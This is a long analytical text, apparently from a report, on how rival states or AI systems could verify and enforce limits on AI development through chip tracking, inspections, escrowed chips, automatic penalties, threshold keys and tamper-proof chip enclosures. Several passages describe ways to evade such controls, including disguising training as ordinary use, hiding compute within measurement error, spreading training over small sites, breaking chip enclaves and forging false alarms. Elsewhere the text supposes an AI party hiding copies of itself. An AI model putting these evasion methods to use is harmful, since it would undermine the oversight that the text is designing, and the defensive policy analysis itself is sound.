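| A model's weights | Only if no copy could have left a monitored site | Use a hidden copy, or train the model again |
| AI chips | Yes, for chips that inspectors know about | Buy or make more, or use unregistered ones |
| Electricity supply | Yes, for large sites | Connect another supply |
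| Capacity to make chips | Yes, because few plants make advanced chips | Rebuild, probably over years |
| Knowledge of algorithms | No | It never loses the knowledge |

A government could delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors, who could use its fingerprint to confirm that it was the registered one but couldn't confirm that nobody had saved a copy. Deletion would be believable only if the weights had never been able to leave a guarded site. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping weights in one or a few data centres from the start of training. But they expect that protecting weights against the most capable states could take many years, and the guards would also have to stop the model's owner from copying it. Even a real deletion only delays the owner by the time it takes to train the model again.

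Algorithmic knowledge can't be surrendered, because researchers can't unlearn a training method. A party could share its methods to let the other side catch up, but the recipient couldn't tell whether it had received all of them.

Chips are much better suited to disarmament, because inspectors can count them and watch them being crushed. Switching them off is a weaker step, since their owner can switch them on again within minutes. Chip-making capacity is worth limiting early because it takes a long time to replace, and a party that can't make new chips will take longer to break out of every later stage. Chip plants also make chips for phones and ordinary computers, so the parties would probably limit the plants' output of AI chips instead of closing the plants.

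A state can let inspectors into its buildings, but an AI system bargaining for itself would have less to show them. It might rent its computing power, and giving up a lease proves little if it can rent again under another name. It would also have to convince its rival that no copy of itself was running elsewhere.

### Checking how a rival uses its chips

States may be more willing to limit what their chips do than to destroy them. In a working paper for the research organisation RAND that has not been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues divide the task of checking such limits into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that each declared use of chips took place as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no other data centres. A cheat will choose the check that is easiest to get past, so the system is only as reliable as that check.

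Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four parts. They limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, because smaller projects would be hard to detect without intruding on ordinary computer users.

| Layer | What it could detect | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | False claims about which code and data produced a model | Years away | Skilled attackers have broken similar features |
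| Devices that record traffic between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Months to years away | The most thorough version needs redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power use and heat, plus sample recalculations | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Methods incomplete | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
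| Interviews with staff | Any breach, through inconsistent answers | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Security features inside chips would give the most detailed picture, because the chips could sign records of their own work. But these features have a poor track record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020 with a laptop. If the features in existing chips proved unreliable, replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. New chips could also contain locks that block forbidden work, but this raises the separate question of who controls the locks.

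Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. For example, inspectors could measure a data centre's power use, estimate how much computing it did and compare that with what its owner declared. They could then rerun random samples of the declared work on trusted computers, as in a model inspection. Even if the estimate were accurate to within 5 percent, a state with a million chips could hide the work of 50,000.

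Power readings can also be manipulated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested such software against people trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart think a state could accept a 20 percent slowdown to make its training look like ordinary use of a finished model.

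They consider a simpler restriction promising if countries need an agreement soon. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and allow only a slow connection between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could check this with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. The restriction would hinder permitted work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication could evade it.

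The layers that depend on people work best when a breach requires many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 300 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent. For a team of 20 it would be 18 percent, and probably lower because a state would choose its most loyal staff. If AI systems took over the engineering, such small teams would be more practical.

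Researchers disagree about how soon the technical layers could be ready. Harack and colleagues think separate devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years to develop a secure processor that sits beside each chip, and about another year to produce it and fit it to existing chips. For features inside chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development and four more years before they are widespread. He finds that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature.

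Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons. In a later article in *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) says existing chip security is probably good enough for commercial models, but it might be "foolhardy" to rely on it against a great power.

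All these dates are rough estimates, and Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of them. The estimates assume political support as strong as that behind the American response to the attacks of September 2001. A state that signed an agreement now would probably have to depend on visiting inspectors, informants and spies for the first few years.

### Looking for undeclared chips

A state can prove that it has a data centre by letting inspectors in, but it has no equivalent way to prove that it doesn't have a second one.

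Large sites are hard to hide, but a government that cheats may not need one. Advances in distributed training, which spreads the work over many locations, could let 20 sites with 5,000 chips each do the work of one site with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart think a government could easily afford this even if it cost 30 percent more. A site with 5,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Roughly 500 data centres worldwide have capacities above 10 megawatts, and satellite images are unlikely to show which contain AI chips. Each new generation of chips also does more work with the same power.

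Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves, starting at the fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced ones. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. As with the sampled answers in a model inspection, if one registered chip in a hundred had gone missing, 300 checks would probably detect the loss.

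But sampling can't find chips that nobody registered, and no central register covers the millions of AI chips already in use. Nvidia alone shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. A state that had hidden 1 percent of that number would have about 40,000 chips. By the rule of one and a half from the weapons example, its rival shouldn't agree to go below about 60,000 chips on each side, assuming that strength depends on chips alone.

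How the danger of this hidden stock changes over time depends on what the rival fears. If the rival fears falling behind, hidden chips matter less each year, because both sides can use better algorithms and the declared stocks are larger. If it fears a specific ability, such as disabling its command networks, hidden chips matter more each year, because training a system with that ability takes fewer and fewer chips. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could prevent such violations indefinitely. They see its purpose as showing governments what the newest systems can do, so that they can prepare defences before the technology spreads.

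Searching for hidden chips can look like a threat. Armed forces that rely on AI won't want a rival to know where all their chips are, since the rival could use a register of locations to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues suggest research into monitored data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to secret locations after inspection.

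Very capable AI systems might defeat most of these methods. The most serious attack on a data centre that security experts plan for today involves about a thousand people, but Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state could use 100,000 AI systems as good as human experts. Superintelligent systems might find new ways to make advanced chips outside the monitored plants. If two rivals had such systems, each would have to assume that the other could be hiding a much larger stock, and so would have to stop disarming much earlier.

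## Hostages, escrow and automatic penalties

Inspectors may never be able to prove that a rival has no hidden chips. That matters less if the rival would lose more by using them than it could gain. A hostage creates such a loss, since a party can still break its word but forfeits the hostage if it does.

### What makes a good hostage

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) suggested that Cold War governments could learn from ancient despots and criminals, who had to make agreements work without trust or courts. The ancients exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass to show it was not poisoned, and met in public places where neither side could safely massacre the other.

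Schelling imagined a modern version in which every American five-year-old went to kindergarten in Russia, and each year's class arrived before the previous one left. He thought this would remove any chance of America starting a nuclear war against Russia. But he doubted that Russian children in America would reassure Americans as much. Even if the Soviet government cared about those children, it could hardly have proved it. An AI system might have an advantage, because inspectors could test how much it valued a hostage, though they would face the same difficulties as in testing its other intentions.

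In Schelling's view, two countries that can each destroy the other's cities have in effect exchanged their whole populations as hostages, though no one has moved. This lasts only while neither can destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack, since a successful first strike would free the attacker's own people from the threat. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, therefore saw some virtue in "inhumane" weapons that could hurt civilians but not reach the enemy's missiles. AI that could find all of a rival's submarines would free its owner's people in the same way, by exposing the submarines to a first strike.

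The holder can also misjudge what a hostage is worth to the party that gave it. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England accepted a promise from John Marshall on condition that John hand over his second son, William. John used the delay to hire troops and prepare for a siege. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the boy's brother and the means to make more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William. The hostage failed both because John didn't value him enough and because Stephen wasn't willing to harm him.

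*Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) argues that companies also use hostages, often supporting their dealings with reciprocal pledges, mainly where they have made irreversible investments. One reader of Williamson objects that a pledge works only if the holder would find it worthwhile, when the time comes, to destroy or return the hostage as the agreement requires. A holder that values the hostage highly has reason to keep it or to invent a breach, so a good hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder.

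That conflicts with another use of hostages mentioned in the survey *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, which is to compensate the victim of a breach. A hostage can compensate only a holder who values it. Escrow, in which a third party holds the hostage, reduces the conflict because the party that might profit from an accusation doesn't control the hostage.

### What an AI party could put at risk

A copy of an AI system makes a poor hostage because its owner can spare it while other copies are running, and the holder could run, study or sell it.

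| What the party puts at risk | What losing it costs the party | What the holder could do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of its weights | Almost nothing if other copies exist | Run it and learn from it | The holder values it more than the giver does |
| Chips | A great deal while chips are scarce | Use them, unless they need the owner's key | Newer chips make them less valuable |
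| Electricity from a shared supplier | The use of its data centres | Little, beyond switching it off | The party can build its own supply |
| Money | The amount deposited | Spend it | Growth can make the sum trivial |
| Reputation | Future deals with anyone who hears of the breach | Nothing | A dominant party may not need deals |

Chips are probably the best of these, especially if they run only with the owner's key, because the holder could then destroy them but not use them.

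Reputation can serve as collateral without anyone having to hold it. A government that publicly promises never to threaten other countries' survival puts its future dealings at stake. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which found that the prospect of reputational damage can make assurances believable. They doubt that it would be enough for a state with a decisive advantage. Its own voters might not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and other countries could no longer do it much harm. Such a state would still lose something by breaking its promise, since it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have prospered in peace.

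Patience makes this kind of collateral a stronger deterrent against only some temptations. Suppose other parties' trust is worth 5 a year to an AI system, starting next year. If the system values each year at 90 percent of the one before, the loss of that trust is worth 45 today, so it would steal a single payment of 100. At 99 percent, the loss is 495, and it would not steal the payment. But if cheating brought a permanent gain of 10 a year, the system would cheat no matter how patient it was.

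Exact copies of a model could share a reputation if other parties recognised the model by its fingerprint. One copy's breach would then damage the reputation of every copy, which is a stronger deterrent than most human groups can create. But the developer could escape the damage by releasing a slightly altered model under a new name, unless other parties also judged the developer.

### Why wasting money proves nothing

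Patell and Guest compare several kinds of cost in a game between two states. The leading state will soon have a decisive advantage. An aggressive leading state would gain V by exploiting that advantage against its rival, and a restrained one would gain nothing. Only the leading state knows which type it is. It first sends a signal that costs m. The rival sees the signal and either waits or starts a preventive war, which costs each side c. If the rival waits, the leading state gets its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Being exploited is the worst outcome for the rival.

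| Kind of cost | Example | What an aggressive state gets by exploiting its advantage | What it gets by holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk: the state pays at once, whatever it does later | A gift to the rival | V − m | −m |
| Instalment: the state pays later, whatever it does | A fixed yearly contribution to a shared fund | V − m | −m |
| Tying hands: the state pays only if it breaks its word | Reputation | V − m | 0 |
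| Reducible: the state pays at once and recovers the cost by keeping its word | A deposit in escrow | V − m | 0 |

With a sunk or instalment cost, an aggressive state does better by V if it exploits its advantage, however large m is, because the payment doesn't change what it wants to do afterwards.

The payment doesn't reveal the state's character either. Suppose V is 100 and war costs each side 20. A restrained state would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to gain 100, so it would match any payment a restrained state would make. Mobilising troops in a crisis can show that a state is determined, since a determined state has more to gain from the signal than a half-hearted one. But an aggressive state, the kind the rival fears, has more to gain from signalling restraint than a restrained one.

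A cost that depends on later conduct can change what the state does. An aggressive state holds back if

m ≥ V

The rival can then keep the peace without finding out which type it faces. In the escrow version of the game, both types make the deposit, because the rival would treat a smaller deposit as a sign of aggression and attack. An aggressive state would reveal itself only in the unusual case where it feared being overtaken so much that it would prefer war now to an advantage it couldn't use. It would then refuse to make the deposit, and the rival would attack.

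The escrow version also assumes that the leading state loses its deposit if the rival attacks first, so its total loss from war is c + m. A real agreement could return the deposit in that case, but the escrow holder would then have to decide who had started the war.

### How large the deposit must be

Suppose an aggressive state could gain 100 by exploiting its advantage.

| Possible gain | Deposit | Result of exploiting the advantage | What an aggressive state does |
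|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60 | Exploits it |
| 100 | 120 | −20 | Holds back |
| 300, after growth | 120 | 180 | Exploits it |
| 300, after growth | 360 | −60 | Holds back |

A deposit of 40 is worth losing to break the promise. In the Norse myth that Friedman tells alongside John Marshall's story, the god Tyr puts his hand in the mouth of the wolf Fenris as a pledge that the gods will untie it. The gods leave the wolf tied up, and Tyr loses his hand.

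The third row shows a power shift. If the rival can see the growth coming, it will expect the deposit to fail and may attack now. Otherwise, it will discover the problem too late to act. If the gain doubled every year, a deposit of 120 would be large enough for only about three months.

Patell and Guest suggest adding to the deposit as the economy grows. A state with resources worth 200 that pledged 60 percent of them would deposit 120. If its resources and the possible gain both tripled, the deposit would rise to 360 and still be large enough. Hardly any government would pledge so much, and the rival would have to trust the state to keep adding to the deposit. But a missed payment would be a useful warning if the rival could act before the leading state gained its advantage.

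They also suggest depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. These would keep their value better than money, but even a whole museum's collection seems very unlikely to outweigh a decisive advantage.

A deposit can still help even if it is smaller than the largest possible gain, as long as the rival is unsure how large the gain would be. Suppose the rival thinks every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely and will tolerate a 20 percent chance of domination, as in the earlier example of changing intentions. A deposit of 40 would leave a 60 percent chance of domination, so the rival would attack. The deposit would need to be at least 80 to prevent this.

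### Chips held in another country

In Patell and Guest's most practical design, the United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely to train and run its models. If the United States broke its promise of restraint, that country could seize or destroy the chips.

This arrangement reduces the problem of when to return the deposit. If the agreement set a date, or returned the deposit once AI reached a certain level, an aggressive state could wait until then and attack the next day. Chips can stay in escrow indefinitely because their owner can keep using them. The host would have to let the owner replace old chips, and could insist, as in Schelling's kindergarten, that the new ones arrive before the old ones leave. If the owner wanted an end date, Patell and Guest suggest setting it well after the owner reaches a given level of AI. The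 rival would then have time to catch up or negotiate a new international order.

The size of the deposit remains a problem. Baker and colleagues assume a price of $30,000 a chip in their study of verification. At that price, a million chips would cost $30 billion to replace, which is very little compared with the possible gains from dominating a rival. But the replacement cost understates the loss, because the owner would also have to do without the chips during a conflict. If most of its computing power were abroad, it would have to carry out the attack with what it had at home. So a large deposit would reduce the owner's ability to win as well as its incentive to attack.

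An aggressive state could also take the deposit back by force, with the same capabilities it was using against its rival. With a gain of 100 and a deposit of 120, the deposit fails as a deterrent once the state thinks it has more than a one in six chance of recovering it. The host could make recovery harder by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack. The aggressor would then have to strike the rival and the host at the same moment, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. Sharing the deposit among several countries would also make recovery harder, but AI that could disable computer networks in many places at once would reduce that protection.

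An aggressor might find it easier to pay the host not to destroy the chips. Schelling gives the example of a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The bet should persuade the seller that the buyer won't go higher, but the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it, freeing the buyer to pay more. Similarly, if the chips were worth 120 to their owner and 10 to the host, any payment between those figures would leave both better off than destroying them. A host who places little value on the chips has little reason to steal them, but is also cheap to buy off. Schelling's remedy is to involve many third parties, so that negotiating with all of them costs too much.

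The owner also faces a risk, because it must send its models to the chips to use them, and the host could try to copy the weights. Secure enclaves might prevent this, though skilled attackers have broken some. The owner could run only its less valuable models abroad, but it would then lose less if the host destroyed the chips. Harack and colleagues consider a data centre verified by both rivals for confidential computing, and such a data centre might ease both sides' worries. They think an agreement to share AI chips can be verified today if the sender can tolerate the risk that the recipient misuses them. An escrow agreement would involve a similar risk.

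### Penalties that carry themselves out

A government would not have to trust a host if the penalty took effect without anyone deciding to impose it. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation. If credible evidence showed that a state had launched a first strike, some of its own key assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial networks, would lock or self-destruct. Their simplest example is a switch that cuts the power to a state's most important military data centres. They think rivals may already have a manual version, since Chinese state-sponsored hackers have gained hidden access to American infrastructure.

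Like a deposit, the penalty is weak if its owner can build replacements outside the system, and it needs the same protection against successors that have made no promises. A rule triggering the penalty whenever the state builds such systems would help only if someone detected them.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent. Under its "snapback" clause, any participant could tell the UN Security Council that another was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions the deal had lifted would then return unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them off. Permanent members can normally veto sanctions, but here a veto could only block a resolution to stop them, so Iran's friends on the Council couldn't protect it. An agreement between the United States and China would need a similar rule, because both have vetoes.

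Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. The clause made the legal decision automatic, but governments still had to enforce the sanctions. A power switch wouldn't depend on anyone's cooperation in this way, but mistakes would be much harder to correct.

Suppose a state would lose 120 from the penalty and 20 from the war the penalty is meant to prevent. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that a false alarm triggers the penalty, and the state values each year at 90 percent of the one before, its expected loss from false alarms is about 11 in today's terms. At 2 percent a year, the expected loss is about 20, as much as the war. A larger penalty deters more but also increases the loss from a false alarm, so the state would want better evidence before agreeing to one.

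A rival might also cause a false alarm on purpose, perhaps just before an attack. It would have to forge evidence of a strike, which Patell and Guest think may be harder than jamming a signal. But if the trigger relied on physical sensors, such as radar or seismometers, faking an attack might be easier than hiding a real one. AI systems that could produce convincing false data would add to the danger.

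Letting someone cancel the penalty would protect against mistakes, but a state with a decisive advantage might be able to force a cancellation. One compromise is to lock the assets at once and destroy them gradually, giving investigators time to clear an innocent state. How long that should take depends on the breakout time. A one-week lock would do little if the attack was over by then, though it would matter more if the attacker needed the locked systems to win.

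Even a short lock could be dangerous if the rival knew about it. Schelling recalls that hurricane winds once disabled a very large share of America's main bomber force. He thought it much safer for an enemy to know only that such things could happen than to know exactly when. The rival must be able to see that an automatic penalty works, so a false alarm would also reveal when its opponent was weakest.

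Schelling's discussion of false alarms suggests a partial answer. He distinguishes inspection that catches the guilty from inspection that lets the innocent prove their innocence. He argues that the second kind matters more in a crisis, because both sides want to convey the truth and have no time to set up a way to do it. He recommends building more inspection capacity in peacetime than an agreement needs. For an automatic penalty, this could mean keeping inspectors at both sides' command centres and agreeing beforehand what records would clear a state. If AI systems could launch and answer attacks within minutes, the records would have to be ready and checkable by machine.

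Patell and Guest regard all this as exploratory. They think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much of its sovereignty today, and far from obvious that it should. It might reconsider if it thought a preventive war was close. Schelling noted that a country known to be on the verge of an unstoppable weapon could have reason to renounce it, if it could do so believably, to keep its enemy from making a desperate last-minute attack. But a deposit or a switch takes time to build and test, so a government that waited for the crisis would probably be too late.

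## Joint control through shared keys

A penalty takes effect only after somebody has broken the agreement, and a party that expects to win quickly may decide to accept it. Joint control works earlier, because no party can use the dangerous system without the others' consent. The Thor missiles that Britain hosted worked this way, but their two keys were effective only while the launchers were guarded, because anyone who captured a missile could probably have taken the lock apart eventually. Encrypted model weights remain protected after theft, because a thief could keep them for years and still be unable to use them without the key.

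### Splitting a key

A threshold key is a cryptographic key split into n shares so that any t of them, but no fewer, are enough to use it. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

Suppose the secret is 11, and three parties want any two of them to be able to recover it. The arithmetic wraps round at 17, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 17 counts as 0, 18 as 1 and −1 as 16.

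1. Pick a random number, here 5, and draw the line 11 + 5x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0.
2. Give the first party the height at x = 1, which is 16. Give the second party the height at x = 2, which is 21 and counts as 4. Give the third party the height at x = 3, which is 26 and counts as 9.
3. To recover the secret, any two parties work out how much the line rises per step and follow it back to x = 0.

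The first and second parties see the line go from 16 to 4. That change of −12 counts as 5, so one step back from 16 is 11. The second and third see the line rise by 5, and two steps back from 4 is −6, which also counts as 11. The first and third are two steps apart and see a change of −7, which counts as 10. The line therefore rises by 5 per step, and they get 11 too.

One party alone learns nothing about the secret. The first party knows only that the line passes through 16 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the line would rise by 16 per step, and if it were 3, by 13. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and because the slope was chosen at random, all 17 remain equally likely. More computing power doesn't help, so even a superintelligent party couldn't work out the secret from too few shares. Real keys use a number about 77 digits long instead of 17. When three parties must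 agree, the line is replaced by a curve that takes three points to determine.

Whoever draws the line knows the secret, which rivals wouldn't accept. Each party can instead draw a random line of its own, keep one point on it and send one to each of the others. Each then adds the point it kept to the two it received. The sums lie on a new line whose secret nobody has seen.

The parties can also use the key without putting it back together. If they want three times the secret, each multiplies its own share by 3, which gives 14, 12 and 10. Any two of these lead back to 16, which is correct because 3 × 11 is 33, and 33 counts as 16. In this example anyone could divide by 3 to find the 11, but real systems use operations that nobody knows how to reverse. Key-holders can sign an order this way without the complete key ever existing on any machine.

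### How many must agree

Misusing the key takes t dishonest holders, and blocking its use takes n − t + 1 refusals. With n fixed, raising t therefore makes misuse harder and obstruction easier. In the table, each holder has a 5 percent chance of abusing its share or losing it to a thief, and a 5 percent chance of refusing or being unreachable. Holders fail independently.

| Rule | Holders needed to misuse the key | Refusals needed to block it | Chance of misuse | Chance of a block |
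|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Rivals would probably reject a 3-of-5 key, even though it looks like a good compromise. Aarne and Petrie point out that a majority could collude against one state, for instance by passing a rule that slows down the type of chip it mainly uses. Major powers would therefore insist on a veto, which leaves two rivals with a 2-of-2 key and a one in ten chance of getting stuck.

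They could reduce the accidental part of that risk by splitting each half again among a government's own agencies, say so that any three of five could use it. With the same 5 percent figures, the chance of a block falls to about 0.2 percent. This helps with lost keys and absent officials, but not with a government that refuses. Smaller states could share a single seat in the same way, which would give them a reason to join.

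Copies of one model wouldn't be independent holders, so five shares held by them would protect little better than one. Collusion is also harder to notice than the theft of a metal key, because a share is only a number, and its holder can pass a copy to a conspirator without leaving any sign.

Refreshing the shares helps against a thief who collects them slowly. The three parties add a second random line whose secret is 0, say 3x, which changes their shares from 16, 4 and 9 to 2, 10 and 1 but leaves the secret at 11. A thief who took the first party's old share in January and the second party's new one in March would get the wrong secret, 5. Refreshing doesn't help if the thief collects two shares between refreshes, or if somebody has already put the key together.

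### What a shared key can control

| What needs consent | How the key works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stored weights | The parties encrypt the weights and split the key | Whoever opens the file once can keep a copy |
| Running a model | Chips decrypt the weights only with a current permit | The chips' owner breaks into them |
| Starting a large training run | Chips begin only after enough parties sign an approval | The owner divides the work into small runs, or trains elsewhere |
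| Changing a chip's rules | The chip accepts new software only if enough parties have signed it | The parties disagree, and outdated rules stay in force |

A shared key over stored weights suits a model that nobody plans to use, such as the spare copy a guarantor might keep for a weaker system. It is much less useful for a working model, because once the parties open the file on an ordinary computer, the computer's owner can copy the weights and use them again without the other parties' consent.

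Training runs suit joint approval because there are few of them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that only a few companies will be able to do frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. Regulators could eventually approve each run in advance, as they do with rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. According to Ansari, Belfield would also have all the parties to an agreement approve large runs cryptographically. If a run takes months, waiting a week for signatures adds little delay. A model in daily use may answer millions of requests, so the parties would have to approve those in bulk, perhaps with a permit that lasts a week or covers a fixed amount of computing.

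### Running a model without handing over its weights

To keep control after the first use, the parties need a way to run the model without ever exposing its weights. There are four main candidates.

| Method | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model splitting: each party runs some of the layers | No party has all the weights | Delay each time activations travel between sites |
| Secure multi-party computation: the parties calculate with shares of every number | Weights and inputs, unless enough parties collude | Heavy traffic between the parties and much slower answers |
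| Homomorphic encryption: a computer calculates with numbers that stay encrypted | Weights and inputs, even from the computer's owner | Often thousands of times as much computing, or more |
| Secure enclave: a chip decrypts the weights only in a protected area | Weights and inputs, as long as the chip resists attack | A slowdown of a few percent |

*Model splitting* is the simplest method of joint control. One party runs the first half of the model's layers and sends the activations to the other party, which runs the rest. Either can stop the model by withdrawing. If the halves were in Washington and Beijing, each word would need a round trip of about a tenth of a second through optical fibre, which would limit the model to about ten words a second. But each party sees the inputs and outputs of the other's half, and with enough examples it could train a replacement and run the model without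 the other's consent.

*Secure multi-party computation* extends the method of multiplying shares. Each party can add secret numbers, or multiply them by a known one, by working on its own shares. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder because the product of two lines is a curve, and the parties have to exchange messages to turn it back into a line. Large models also include steps such as comparing two numbers, which take many more messages.

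*Homomorphic encryption* avoids the messages and does not require trusting the chip, but it takes too much computation for regular use with large models. Rivals might still use it for a short test of a small model.

Of the four options, only *secure enclaves* combine strong protection with acceptable speed, but they require trusting the hardware. In the sources Ansari reviewed, the enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips protected work on a single chip, while a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Nvidia had indicated that later chips would close this gap. The makers of such enclaves generally don't claim to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and an owner who wants to break an agreement has physical access to the chip.

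### Chips with built-in rules

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware designed to work even if its owner can't be trusted. They would seal each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor", which would sit between the chip and the outside world and read all the data and instructions passing between them. It could encrypt weights so that only named devices could open them, sign statements about what the chip had done, and block work that broke the rules. The rules would be software. Depending on how the parties set up the chip, its owner alone or a group of states acting together could change them, and they could require several states to approve any large new training run.

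If sensors in the enclosure detected an attempt to open it, the device would erase its secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the technical volume of the same series, describe several ways to do this:

- Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip.
- Manufacturers could build in thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny gaps that close permanently when triggered.
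- An electrical pulse could ignite nanothermite, a material that burns at great heat, on the chip's surface.

Seals and cameras that only reveal tampering are enough against a party that wants to hide its cheating, but they cannot stop one that has grown strong enough to cheat openly. A commitment about how a party will use its chips in future therefore needs an enclosure that disables the chips before anyone can remove the rules on their use.

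Such an enclosure is hard to build around an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the top American rating for tamper protection, all of them for cryptographic work. The newest AI chips give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to release while keeping tools out. They also estimate that encrypting the traffic between closely linked H100 chips would use about 3 percent of a chip's computing power, and encrypting everything sent to and from its memory about 11 percent.

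Rivals would also have to trust whoever made the enclosure and the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could contribute its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two agreed. Each side could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them secure. Building each other's processors wouldn't work, because a side could hide a way to switch off its rival's computers.

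Joint control of AI training through shared keys is not ready for use. Ansari's review of April 2026 gives cryptographic control of training by several parties the lowest of four readiness grades, "speculative", and finds no prototype. It leaves open how the parties would manage their keys, who would get to sign, how much delay the signatures would add and what would happen if a signatory didn't respond. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but it does not enforce decisions made jointly by several governments.

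They estimate that building the hardware into all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the transition would be complete between the autumn of 2030 and late 2034. Replacing the network cards of existing chips with secure ones would be quicker, but an attacker could separate added parts from the chip more easily. Software on today's processors would be quicker still and could help show how somebody had used a chip, but it couldn't stop the owner from running other software.

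### When a signature doesn't come

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after a period such as three months, and chips stop working unless they receive a new one. This prevents owners from staying on an old version with a known flaw. A majority of approvers can extend the current rules, so a single approver can't stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

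Suppose there are three approvers, A, B and C, and A secretly finds a way round the locks on its own chips. Without the extension, A could refuse to sign anything, and its rivals' chips would shut down within three months while its own kept running. With the extension, B and C could carry on under the old rules, but they could also jointly threaten to let the rules lapse unless A gave in to their demands.

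Letting any single approver extend the rules would prevent that threat, but it would also let an approver evade new rules. All three might agree on stricter rules in March, while A also signed an extension of the old ones for a few of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a sealed device that numbers every signature, so that nobody could approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

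With only two rivals, a majority means both, so the extension adds nothing. The two have to choose in advance what happens when they disagree. They could fall back on a set of rules that allows ordinary use of AI but no frontier research, though Aarne and Petrie think this would be very difficult to build into early versions. Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting that either rival could veto, and treating this as a benefit, because AI development could then proceed only with every major party's consent.

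A signatory may also be unreachable. If its silence counts as consent, an attacker can cut its cables and proceed without its approval. If silence counts as refusal, whoever cuts the cables can eventually stop every chip that needs its signature.

Permit length involves a similar choice. If permits last three months and the parties renew them every month, a state that is refused renewal still has two to three months of computing. A shorter permit would stop an aggressor sooner, but it would also let a rival about to attack shut down its victim's AI defences sooner.

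### Putting the party itself under the lock

Joint control may be stronger among AI systems than among people. People can share control of a missile, but each person can still think, recruit allies or build another weapon without anyone's permission. An AI system does all its thinking on chips. If two rival systems could run only on chips that needed both sides' permission, each would need the other's consent to plan an attack, improve itself or train a successor.

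Joint control would also solve part of the succession problem. If each system needed its rival's signature for large training runs, the rival could first check what any new system was for. The two could do this without merging into one successor, so each would keep its own goals.

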